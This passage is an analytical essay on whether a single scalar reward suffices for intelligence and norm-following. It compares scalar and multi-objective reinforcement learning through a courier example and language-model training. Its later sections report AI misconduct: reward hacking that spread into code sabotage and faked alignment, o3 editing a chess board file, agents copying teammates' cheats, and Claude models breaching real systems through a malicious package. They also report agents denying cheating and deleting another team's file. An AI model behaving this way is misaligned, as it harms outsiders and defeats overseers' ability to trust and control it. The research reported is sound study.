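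A reward machine cannot count without limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a reward that depends on how many times the agent has reached some state. The fine that doubles with every offence is another example, although a designer who stops the doubling after ten offences needs only eleven states. Running totals of parcels are easier to store as numbers, as in stock augmentation. The machine can also track only the events its detector picks up. If the cameras miss an entry, the machine stays in the "all clear" state while the courier drives past the cafés.

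### How norms multiply the states

The agent learns on pairs that combine a state of the environment with a state of the machine. If the town has 400 squares, the five-state machine above gives 2,000 pairs, which is easily manageable. But the number of pairs multiplies with each norm that needs its own memory. Twenty independent norms that each require remembering one yes or no have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, which gives about 419 million pairs for the same 400 squares.

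A learner that keeps a table with a value for every pair and action cannot try them all. But many combinations may never occur, and a neural network does not need the table. It can take the twenty yes-or-no answers as inputs and apply what it learns in one combination to similar ones. Q-learning with a table is guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, but, as Toro Icarte and colleagues note, the usual neural-network version has no such guarantee.

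Vector rewards share this difficulty, so it does not count specifically against scalar reward. If the courier received a separate number for each of the twenty norms, the number for overstaying would still depend on how long it had been in the zone, and the courier would still need that information to choose well. The states multiply because the norms depend on the past, whether or not anyone adds the penalties together. Combining rewards into one number can add to the difficulty when the utility function is curved, but Vamplew and Foale's example, in which utility is the smaller of two totals, shows that an agent with vector rewards then needs running totals too.

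Toro Icarte and colleagues let the agent learn from fewer moves by showing it the machine's rules. Suppose the courier moves between two squares inside the zone with two steps left. From the rules, it can work out that the same move would have brought no penalty with three steps left, and a penalty of 10 with one step left or with a report due. One real move therefore gives it a training example for every state of the machine. In the coffee example, a robot that enters the office without coffee still learns how to get there when it does have coffee. If the agent stores its value estimates in a table, this method is still guaranteed to reach an optimal policy. But if a single machine tracked all twenty norms, the agent would have to generate about a million examples from each move.

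Another of their methods trains a separate policy for each move between machine states and a higher-level policy to choose among them. It can learn quickly but may settle on a route that isn't the best. For example, the policy for fetching coffee sends the agent to the nearest coffee machine, even when a more distant one would make the whole trip shorter. In experiments with small grids and continuous control tasks, agents that used the state machine's structure learned from less experience and ended with better policies.

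All these agents maximise a single number, so the experiments show that a scalar learner can learn from history-based reward, at least when it is given the code that computes the reward as well as the reward itself. Toro Icarte and colleagues see little reason to hide the code from the agent, since someone has to program the reward anyway. Their argument is reasonable for a courier, but harder to apply if the reward comes from a person's approval.

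### Rewards that arrive only at the end

History-based reward poses another difficulty besides memory. In their forum post, Vamplew and colleagues consider an agent that should maximize one objective provided that it reaches a threshold on another. Suppose the courier's customer rating rises by 1 for each satisfied customer and falls by 1 for each complaint, and the town counts the day's parcels only if the rating is at least 5 in the evening. The rating may reach 5 at noon and fall below 5 by evening, so nobody can know at noon whether the parcels will count. The critics conclude that a scalar agent must receive zero reward until the end of the day.

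This does not follow, because the town can give provisional rewards. In the recipe from Bowling and colleagues, the reward at each step is the change in utility, and the utility of an unfinished day can be the score the day would get if it ended now. If the courier has delivered 8 parcels when its rating reaches 5, the courier receives 8. If a complaint then lowers the rating to 4, the town takes the 8 back. If the courier has delivered 15 parcels when the rating recovers, the courier receives 15. The rewards always add up to the day's true score.

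They still provide no guidance before the rating first reaches 5. The designer can fix this with reward shaping, which adds an extra payment to each step:

extra payment = γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

The potential Φ is a number that the designer assigns to each state. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding such rewards does not change which policies are optimal, as Toro Icarte and colleagues recount. If Φ is the courier's rating during the day and 0 at the start and the end, with no discounting, each satisfied customer brings an immediate bonus of 1, and the town takes back the net bonus in the evening. The courier gets frequent feedback on its rating but cannot gain overall by collecting ratings for their own sake.

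Designers can therefore often reduce the problem of sparse reward, but only if they keep the separate totals and know what counts as progress. Vamplew and colleagues' better question is why, if the agent needs running totals in its state anyway, designers shouldn't let it learn from them directly instead of "restricting it to maximising the sparse scalar reward".

A defender can answer that the agent isn't restricted to learning from reward alone. In the 2021 paper, reward is one observation among many, and the agent may use everything it observes to get more reward. If its state includes the running totals, it can learn to predict how each action will change them. In their journal article, Vamplew and colleagues reply to a similar suggestion by saying that a scalar agent would have to modify its own internal structure to gain multi-objective abilities. But a neural network already changes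 its internal structure as it learns, and it can learn to predict a running total in the same way as any other observation.

The scalar agent is not given the rule that turns totals into reward. A courier paid the smaller of two district totals has to learn from experience that southern parcels stop earning anything once the south is ahead. An agent that receives the totals and the town's utility function does not have to learn this. The critics' agent has this advantage because it is given the rule, and an agent that can read a reward machine has a similar advantage while still maximising a single number.

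Living creatures also seem to need more frequent feedback than their ultimate goal provides. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of taste, which rewards an animal for eating a nutrient long before the nutrient benefits it. They add that a team of rovers searching another planet for life would learn very slowly from a single reward at the end, and much faster from short-term rewards for activities that tend to lead to success. They also cite research in which splitting a sparse scalar reward into several parts helped agents learn. A defender of the hypothesis can accept these points, since the parts serve the original reward.

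Vector rewards also have drawbacks. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that multi-objective learning generally needs more computation than single-objective learning, that the gap grows as objectives are added, and that researchers have spent much less effort optimising its algorithms. They estimate that the field makes up less than 1% of reinforcement learning research.

### Experiments with separate and merged rewards

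The critics' own evidence comes partly from work on side effects. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) wanted agents to do a task without disturbing their surroundings, for example by knocking things over. In each test environment, they gave the agents a task reward but judged them by a separate performance function that described what a designer would want. The multi-objective agents also received a reward for low impact, calculated from the state of the environment, and chose actions by rules based on lexicographic ordering. The researchers compared them with a single-objective Q-learning agent.

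Such a comparison tests scalar reward only if both kinds of agent receive the measure of impact, one as a separate number and the other as part of its reward. An agent that receives no information about side effects will cause them whatever form its reward takes. The critics later say that single-objective agents needed much more tuning, which is more relevant because it concerns the search for suitable weights. But the forum post gives no figures for the difference and makes the claim only for some problems.

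The multi-objective agents had difficulties too. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues found that rules based on strict ordering work badly with noisy estimates. If two actions are equally safe but the agent's estimates of their safety differ slightly, the agent can choose based on that error and ignore the task. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) report in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* that the agents that combined strict ordering with a safety threshold also sometimes stopped doing anything useful during learning, when the risk of crossing the threshold was too high.

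Smith and colleagues replaced the threshold with a smooth function that treats losses as much more serious than gains. They transform the value x of each objective and add the results:

- If x is positive, it counts as ln(x + 1).
- If x is zero or negative, it counts as 1 − e⁻ˣ.

A loss of 1 on one objective then cancels a gain of about 4.6 on another, and a loss of 3 cancels a gain of about 194 million. The function never gives any objective strict priority, but in practice few gains can make up for a serious loss. It learned faster than the thresholded method on three of four tasks from earlier work, and both methods performed equally well once they had learned. It was also less sensitive to changes in the scale of the objectives. Both methods keep the objectives separate, so this result is not evidence for vectors over scalars, but it suggests that strict priority is hard to learn even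 for an agent designed to handle several objectives.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares merged and separate feedback directly. Its agent learns rewards from several teachers who want different things. Each teacher sees pairs of short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The agent trains a separate reward model, a network that predicts reward, for each teacher, while some baseline agents pool the feedback into one model. Adikari and colleagues ran five trials in each of four simulated environments, which involved landing a spacecraft, two kinds of locomotion and closing a drawer. Their agent stayed closest to the reference agent, called the oracle, on both objectives at once.

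Pooling hurts because, if one teacher prefers a fast clip and another prefers the slow one, a single model has to treat their disagreement as noise, whereas two models can learn what each teacher wants. The agent then trains a population of policies, each of which maximises an ordinary weighted sum of the learned rewards with a single-objective algorithm, rather than learning from a vector as the critics recommend. The experiment supports keeping people's judgements separate until someone decides how to weigh them, but it gives no reason to think that a policy needs more than a scalar reward after that.

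Learning several rewards from people's choices is also harder in principle. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let a person comparing two courses of action give one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable because each is better in some respect. The usual single-reward method ignores incomparable pairs. Its loss, the measure of error, is convex, so a learner that reduces it step by step cannot get stuck above its lowest value.

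They prove that no reasonable model of the four answers has this property with two or more objectives. If two routes are equally fast and safe, a person calls them equally good. Making one route faster but less safe, or safer but slower, should eventually lead the person to call them incomparable. Because that answer becomes more likely in both directions, its error has a peak between them, where a bowl-shaped error would be lowest. Drago and colleagues add that the learner also loses a complete ranking of outcomes and the guarantee of a single best behaviour. Designers who want vector rewards because people's values conflict have to accept these drawbacks, although merging the values hides the conflict without resolving it.

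None of these experiments gives a scalar learner and a vector learner the same memory, the same information and the same knowledge of the utility function. The driving experiment by Mayoral-Macau and colleagues comes closer, since both cars learned from the same measures of progress and safety. However, only the car with two rewards could adjust their relative weights as it learned.

### Priorities in the training of language models

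Developers of language models regularly merge several scores into one reward, and sometimes want one of them to come first. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes the training of agents that search for information before they answer a question. Their main score is F1, which measures how well the answer matches a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. A second score, also between 0 and 1, measures progress in retrieving useful material. The combined reward is

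answer score + 0.25 × retrieval progress

The retrieval bonus is at most 0.25, so a perfect answer always beats a completely wrong one. This is weaker than lexical priority, because an answer that scores 0.6 after a perfect search gets 0.85 and beats one that scores 0.8 with no retrieval progress. To rule out every reversal, the multiplier would have to be smaller than the smallest gap between two answer scores, which is the same condition as for a penalty that replaces strict priority.

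Before choosing a multiplier of 0.25, the researchers tried several on 768 saved groups of five attempts each and counted how often the bonus reversed the order of two attempts with different answer scores. They accepted some risk of reversal because the bonus helps the agent learn. This kind of training rewards an attempt for being better than the others in its group, so when all five answers are equally wrong, the agent can't learn from the answer score. It can still learn from the bonus, which favours the attempts that searched better.

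A mistake in the formula can defeat the priority altogether. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a small language model to propose research ideas. Another model judges each idea against nine criteria and gives 1 for each criterion met and 0 otherwise. Five criteria are primary, including feasibility and a sound method, and four are secondary, including good writing and innovation. The paper describes its reward as lexicographic, with primary criteria first. But by the printed formula, an idea that meets at least four primary criteria earns one point for each of those and nothing for the secondary ones, whereas any other idea earns one point for every criterion of either kind. The table compares this with a formula that counts each primary criterion five times:

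| Primary criteria met | Secondary criteria met | Printed formula | 5 × primary + secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 29 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

An idea that meets three primary and four secondary criteria earns 7, more than the 5 for an idea that meets every primary criterion. Revising the first idea to meet a fourth primary criterion lowers its reward from 7 to 4. The formula in the last column avoids this because one more primary criterion adds 5, while all the secondary criteria together add only 4. That formula ranks finished ideas in the intended order with a single number, so the problem is the formula that gives 7 and 4, not scalar reward.

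The model still improved with training. In the evaluation, its revised ideas met the method criterion 58% of the time, up from 39% before training, and the risk criterion 35% of the time, up from 19%. *EvoIdeator* attributes the model's weaker results on innovation and length to the priority of the primary criteria. But innovation also rose with training, from 41% to 47%, and was low only compared with a much larger model. On average, first drafts met about 1.5 of the five primary criteria, and revised ideas met about 3.2. If the training judge was about as strict as the evaluation judge, and the code matched the printed formula, the reward for most ideas was simply the number of the nine criteria they met, with no priority for any of them.

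## Whether abilities and respect for norms arise from a single reward

Defenders who say the hypothesis is about how intelligence arises still have to show that intelligence does arise from a single reward. They need separate evidence that respect for norms does too, since a capable courier may still cut through a pedestrian zone.

### What AlphaZero learned from wins and losses

Silver and colleagues use AlphaZero as their main example. Earlier researchers had divided Go into abilities with separate objectives, such as memorising opening sequences, recognising patterns of good shape and searching local moves for tactics, and then struggled to combine them. AlphaZero's only reward was +1 or −1 at the end of each game. It discovered new openings, used shapes that surprised experts and learned how local battles affect one another. The same algorithm learned different abilities in chess, such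 as keeping the king safe and the pieces mobile.

This is good evidence that a simple reward can produce abilities that nobody rewarded directly. But Go has a fixed board, no hidden information and an undisputed winner, and a computer can simulate millions of games. Silver and colleagues accept that their examples are "far narrower in scope" than the environments animals face.

AlphaZero also learned to play safe when ahead, which looks like prudence. Suppose one move wins by 1 point for certain, while another has a 90% chance of winning by 20 and a 10% chance of losing by 5. If the reward is 1 for any win and −1 for any loss, the safe move averages 1 and the risky one 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the program plays safe. If the reward were the margin of victory, the safe move would still average 1 but the risky one would average 17.5. The program would then gamble, because it plays safe only when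 that earns more reward on average.

### Language models rewarded for correct answers

Reinforcement learning on language models offers a test in a much wider domain. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero in its report *DeepSeek-R1*. The developers took a model that had learned to predict text and trained it further on problems whose answers a program could check. They rewarded it for correct answers and for following a required format, without first showing it examples of the reasoning they wanted.

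On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each question. The model also learned to write longer chains of reasoning, check its steps and try again when an approach failed, although none of these habits was directly rewarded. Later models have scored far higher, but this is still one of the clearest cases of reward bringing out skills that it did not specify.

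It is not a clean test of the hypothesis, because the model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including mathematics in which people check and correct their work. Without that training, it would almost never have received a reward to learn from. A model choosing at random among 100,000 word fragments would produce any particular string of five about once in 10²⁵ attempts.

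In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues tested how much reinforcement learning adds to a model's abilities. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more problems when allowed a large number of attempts. In those experiments, at least, reward seems mainly to have made models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally.

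Silver and colleagues anticipated part of this difficulty when they argued that learning from a fixed collection of data is enough only for problems "already to a large extent solved within the available data". By that standard, a language model's ability to reason well after training on millions of human solutions is weak evidence of what reward alone could achieve. It does not refute the hypothesis either, because Silver and colleagues claimed only that reward is enough. The model learned most of its language by predicting text, which shows that reward is not necessary for that ability.

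DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often switched between languages, since a correct answer earned the same reward either way. When DeepSeek trained the successor, R1, it added a score for keeping to one language to the score for accuracy, forming a single reward, and accepted a slight loss in performance. Reasoning in one language is a small norm, but it did not arise from the reward for correct answers, so the developers had to reward it explicitly.

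### Agents with a separate learner for each need

The critics could accept that one reward produces abilities and still argue that several produce them better. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches using a simulated agent that had to maintain four internal levels, like an animal's water and blood sugar. Each level started at 0.5, had a target of 5 and fell by 0.004 at every step. Four resources lay in different parts of a grid, so an agent that stayed beside one would run short of the others.

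The single-reward agent had one neural network, which learned from a reward that combined all four levels. The modular agent had four smaller networks, each rewarded for only one level. Each of these networks estimated how good every move would be for its own level, and the agent took the move with the highest total across the four estimates. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters and trained for 30,000 steps.

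The modular agent needed almost no deliberate exploration. Learning agents usually start by exploring with many random moves, and the single-reward agent did better when this period was longer. With only one step of initial exploration, the modular agent did as well as or better than the best single-reward agents. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each of its networks learned from exploration driven by the others. When the agent goes to water because it is thirsty, for example, the network responsible for food learns about a place to which it would not have led the agent.

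Halfway through some runs, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20, a value neither agent had met. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, while the single-reward agent lost control of them and did not clearly recover. However, the reward formulas may explain much of this difference. If d₁ to d₄ are the distances of the four levels from their targets, the single reward is the reduction in

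√(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

whereas each module's reward is the reduction in the square of its own distance. Fixing the fourth level at 20 makes d₄ equal to 15. Now suppose that the first level is 1 away from its target, the second and third are on target, and the agent corrects the first:

| Reward for the correction | Fourth level on target | Fourth level fixed at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward in the experiment | 1 | 0.002 |
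| Reward to the first module | 1 | 1 |
| Single reward that adds the four squares | 1 | 1 |

The disturbance therefore removed nearly all of the single-reward agent's incentive to correct small errors in its other levels. A single reward that added the squares would not have had this problem, but the 2022 experiments did not test one. They show only that one particular way of combining needs is fragile.

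*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), the journal article that followed, extended the comparison to various environments. Modular agents again explored without special encouragement and coped better when the environment changed. They also kept their levels steadier than single-reward agents as the number of needs grew. The article attributes these advantages partly to exploration and partly to the separate networks' more efficient representations of what they have learned.

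A well-designed single reward can also help an agent do much better in a changing world. *The pursuit of happiness* describes agents looking for food on a grid of 49 squares, where the food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps. An agent rewarded only for food collected an average of 840. Another agent, whose reward also reflected how the food compared with what it expected and with a standard it aspired to, collected an average of 2,846 while still learning from one number. It was not tested against a modular agent, so the two results do not show which design is best.

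The modular agents challenge the engineering conjecture more than they challenge the hypothesis itself. Dulberg and colleagues judged both designs by one number, the total distance from the four targets, and the modular agent's four learners are a way to reduce it. Sutton distinguishes the problem from the solution, and the four learners are part of the solution.

### Whether dopamine carries one signal

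Dulberg and colleagues also doubt that the brain uses a common currency for its different needs. The classic theory, in which dopamine neurons broadcast an error in predicting reward, suggests that it might. The formula for this error is:

δ = r + γV(new situation) − V(old situation)

Here r is the latest reward and V is the total reward the animal predicts from a given situation. If all the neurons sent the same δ, the brain would learn from a single number.

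Recent findings complicate this account. Hamidi and Deacon cite two of them as support for keeping objectives separate. Lee and colleagues (2024) report that individual dopamine neurons signal errors about different features of a situation. Weber and colleagues (2025) describe several independent pathways that carry reward signals from inside the body and act upstream of dopamine.

Neither finding requires more than one reward, though. Suppose a rat predicts food partly from where it is and partly from what it hears, and V is the sum of the two predictions. The rat turns into a corridor where it has often found food, which raises the first prediction by 3, just as a sound associated with food stops, which lowers the second by 1. With no food yet and no discounting, a neuron that tracks places would signal +3 and one that tracks sounds would signal −1. These signals add up to the single error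 of +2. The neurons differ because the rat has two sources of evidence about food, which may still be its only reward. Lee and colleagues present their model as a way to reconcile the variety among neurons with the classic theory.

The pathways described by Weber and colleagues are closer to the evidence the critics need, since they concern rewards rather than predictions. But signals from several needs could be merged when they reach the dopamine system, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model, where one reward reflects every need. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies that approach to eating. To distinguish the two accounts, experimenters would have to vary hunger and thirst independently and see whether some neurons keep learning about food however thirsty the animal is. Many experiments offer only one kind of reward, such as juice,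 so their results can't be used to distinguish a single reward signal from several.

The biological evidence counts against the idea that one uniform signal drives all learning, but it has not settled whether animals have one reward or many. Neither side can therefore use dopamine to refute the other yet.

### Norms that agents keep because others enforce them

Norms can arise in much the same way as AlphaZero's caution. Suppose the courier is rewarded only for delivering parcels, and wardens patrol the pedestrian zone. If a warden catches the courier, it is held long enough to miss 10 deliveries. On an ordinary day, one short cut through the zone raises deliveries from 8 to 12. If the chance of getting caught is q, a courier that takes the short cut delivers 12 − 10q parcels on average, so it stays out of the zone when q is above 0.4.

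The courier has then learned to respect the zone even though the zone is not part of its reward. But before a holiday, when one short cut means 30 parcels, it would enter even if it were certain to be caught, because 20 parcels are still better than 8. A courier that can see wardens would also learn to enter whenever none is near. Its reward encourages it to avoid wardens, which on most days happens to look like following the norm.

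In a 2022 paper, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how enforcement produces compliance. Their agents foraged for berries, some of which were poisonous. The poison took effect after a delay, so agents had trouble learning which berries were poisonous. In some simulated societies, eating these berries was also taboo. Agents that broke the taboo were visibly marked, and others could punish them.

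Agents learned to avoid the poison better when it was taboo, because punishment came sooner than illness. The researchers then added a second taboo, against a harmless berry. This raised the group's overall returns because it gave agents more practice at enforcement. Agents first learned to punish offenders, and their compliance developed from that enforcement.

These results support a version of what Sutton and Haas suggested about littering, that people keep norms partly because others reward them for it. Each agent maximised a single reward and still learned to follow a rule that had no benefit in itself. However, the researchers had chosen which berries were taboo, arranged for offenders to be marked and made it rewarding to punish them, so the agents learned to comply with norms already built into the environment. In a similar setup, they could presumably have learned to punish anyone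 who helped a neighbour.

### What agents learn when cheating pays

A norm that conflicts with reward is a harder test. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?*, a 2023 paper by Pan, Chan and colleagues, introduced an early test of this kind, the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. In its 134 text adventure games, players pursue goals and make choices that affect other characters. Labels on the scenes record deception, harm and the pursuit of power. The researchers found some tension between scoring well and behaving ethically, but they reduced it by steering agents towards less harmful choices. The games were fiction, and the AI systems tested are now several generations old.

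In a 2025 paper, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which an agent gains reward by fooling the check on its work instead of doing the work. They gave a language model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where it could use them. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to sabotage code, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share its developers' aims, although the tasks had not rewarded any of this.

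So a task reward can produce dispositions towards norms without anyone choosing them, just as it can produce abilities, but they may be the wrong dispositions. In the same paper, however, when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat but did not develop the broader misconduct. The reward favoured the same behaviour in both cases, but the instruction changed what that behaviour meant in light of everything the model had learned from human text. A language model's norms therefore depend on more than its reward, so its good conduct is weak evidence that reward produces good conduct.

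*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told language models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine they cannot beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and never won fairly. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to hack the game in 36% of 123 runs. AlphaZero never cheated, but its environment allowed only legal moves, so we cannot tell from its record whether it would have followed the rules if it could have broken them.

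Other agents can spread cheating as well as punish it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, run on six frontier models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing what others did. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When agents were then given a new problem and an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record was also empty. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

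Rejecting a cheat did little to stop agents from copying it. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. Sanctions did teach agents to comply in the berry experiments, but those agents lost reward themselves and learned from the loss over many episodes. Vaid changed what agents could read about someone else's work. Seeing a rule applied to another agent has a much weaker effect than losing reward for breaking it, and it can also show the observer a method it had not considered.

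### How current agents behave

Developers train current agents on many rewards besides task success, so these agents should respect norms better than a courier rewarded only for delivering parcels. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were doing exercises that required finding a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to it.

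In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode with clearer evidence, the model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

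Claude Mythos 5's behaviour suggests that it had a norm against attacking real systems but did not put that norm first. An agent that gave the norm strict priority would have stopped as soon as it saw a real chance of harming outsiders. Claude Mythos 5 acted more like an agent that avoids attacking systems once it is certain they are real, but treats any evidence that they are real as possibly fake while it still has a task to finish.

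The other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. In re-runs, it attacked much less often when there were clues that it lacked permission. An internal research model stopped when it realised the internet was real, though it continued in most re-runs. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

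Anthropic looked for the cause in its training and found no single cause. The biased reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, so the tasks do not seem to have rewarded it directly. Adding more training environments designed to teach aligned behaviour reduced it. As with DeepSeek's mixed languages, the model followed the norm more closely when developers trained for it.

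Tests for such behaviour usually measure how often agents break rules in situations built to tempt them. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. The security company Gray Swan has tested agents on a broader range of ordinary work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating here includes crossing a boundary as well as tampering with the score. For example, one agent that had to free space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was using.

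| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating rates vary widely, even among models from one developer. This suggests that training capable agents does not inevitably lead to cheating, although the scores do not show what the developers did differently. A low rate in 25 scenarios also does not show how an agent would behave if cheating brought a much larger gain.

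Complaints from everyday use are less controlled evidence. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, sorted by an AI system into overlapping categories. Of these, 217 are classed as reward hacking, 1,566 as overeagerness and 622 as destructive actions. Nobody has verified the reports, and nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident. Still, users seem to complain more about agents that do too much than about agents that fake success.

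The critics cannot use these failures as evidence against scalar reward itself, because no developer or tester trained one model on a single reward and a matching model on separate rewards. The failures could come from faulty checks, poor generalisation or norms missing from the reward, and a vector reward can omit norms too.

### When keeping a norm costs reward

Putting a norm before a task matters only when the two conflict, that is, when some plan that breaks the norm brings more task reward than any plan that keeps it. An agent that fully maximises its task reward will, by definition, break the norm in every such case, however intelligent it is. Wardens can reduce the number of conflicts by ensuring that some breaches bring no extra task reward, but the agent will still break the norm in the conflicts that remain.

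A defender might answer that real agents never maximise perfectly. A courier with little time to think may do better with a fixed aversion to the pedestrian zone than by estimating the risk from wardens at every corner. *The pursuit of happiness* supports the general idea, since its agent collected more food when its internal reward did not simply count food. The aversion could persist after the wardens are gone, just as people often follow rules when nobody is watching. This is the most promising way for respect for norms to emerge from a task reward.

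But the courier would have developed the aversion because breaches interfered with its deliveries. A courier trained in a town without wardens would have no reason to develop it, and one that kept learning after the wardens left could lose it. The courier would also acquire the norms that someone had enforced well enough to affect its deliveries, which may not be the ones the town cares about most.

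The hypothesis can therefore be right about how intelligence arises while the town still has no reason to expect the courier to put respecting the zone ahead of delivering parcels. The town has to include the norm in the reward or enforce it in the streets. Enforcement becomes harder as the courier becomes more capable, because the abilities that help it deliver parcels will also help it find streets where nobody is watching.

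## What happens when priorities change after training

A town that writes a norm into the courier's reward may later decide that the norm matters more than it thought, or that another norm should come first. The critics argue that an agent trained on a single combined reward then has to learn again, while an agent with a vector reward can adapt almost at once. Neither of the defenders' replies addresses this directly. A history-based reward can also express the new priorities, but the courier was trained on the old ones, and a theory of how intelligence arises doesn't explain how to redirect a courier the town already has.

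### Keeping a value for each objective

The critics' example is a self-driving car whose reward combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use. Fuel then becomes much more expensive. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each minute of travel costs the owner €0.50 and that the car can make a regular journey in three ways:

| Driving style | Minutes | Litres | Cost at €1 a litre | Cost at €2 | Cost at €5 |
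|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30 | 6 | 21 | 27 | 45 |
| Steady | 36 | 4 | 22 | 26 | 38 |
| Slow | 44 | 3 | 25 | 28 | 37 |

A car trained only on the merged costs at €1 a litre has learned the numbers 21, 22 and 25, but it cannot work out the new costs from them. A cost of 21 could come from 30 minutes and 6 litres, which would rise to 27 at €2 a litre, or from 40 minutes and 1 litre, which would rise only to 22.

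Multi-policy learning keeps time and fuel separate. For each situation and action, the car estimates how many more minutes and litres the journey will take, and it improves both estimates with every journey. It then finds the best policy for each of many possible fuel prices. Three policies are enough here, because fast driving is cheapest below €1.50 a litre, steady driving between €1.50 and €4, and slow driving above €4. When the price changes, the car recalculates the costs and switches policy without further practice.

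Learning the best policy for each objective on its own would not be enough. Steady driving is neither the fastest style nor the most economical, so a car that learned only those two extremes would miss it. Alternating between fast and slow journeys averages 37 minutes and 4.5 litres, which is worse than steady driving in both time and fuel. With many objectives, learning a separate policy for every weighting becomes impractical. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) instead uses one shared representation of value for all weightings.

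### Putting the priorities into the observation

A defender can get much the same result from a scalar reward by showing the car the current price of fuel, p. The reward for a journey is then

−(0.5 × minutes + p × litres)

If the price of fuel varies during training, the car learns to drive fast when fuel is cheap and steadily when it is expensive. Silver, one of the defenders, helped develop this approach. He co-wrote the 2015 paper *Universal Value Function Approximators*, which describes value estimates that take a goal as an input alongside the state. The critics acknowledge in a footnote that multi-objective learning resembles this work, though they consider their own approach more general.

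An agent can also learn more from merged rewards when the price of fuel varies. If steady driving costs 22 at €1 a litre and 26 at €2, it must use 4 litres, and the remaining 18 must be the cost of time. A network that predicts costs well at every price has in effect learned both the fuel use and the cost of time.

This lets the car adapt to the range of priorities it was trained on. If the price always stayed between €1 and €3, training gave the car no incentive to drive slowly, and its behaviour at €5 depends on how well its network extrapolates. A multi-policy agent trained for the same range has the same limitation, but it uses its data better because it can rescore each journey at every price. A scalar agent can do this only if it also knows the formula and records the minutes and litres.

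In practice the two designs can be nearly identical, differing only in where the merging happens. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) describes multi-objective agents that take a list of weights as input, so that weights of (0.75, 0.25) make the agent favour the first objective.

Including priorities in the agent's observation creates a risk if the agent can influence them. With a penalty of 3 for each entry into the pedestrian zone, the courier's best ordinary day scores 9, but with a penalty of 5, its best ordinary day scores only 8. A courier that expects the town to raise the penalty after complaints therefore has a reason to discourage complaints. Designers can avoid teaching the courier to do this by keeping the penalty fixed within each training episode and choosing it independently of anything the courier does.

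### The cost of preparing for every weighting

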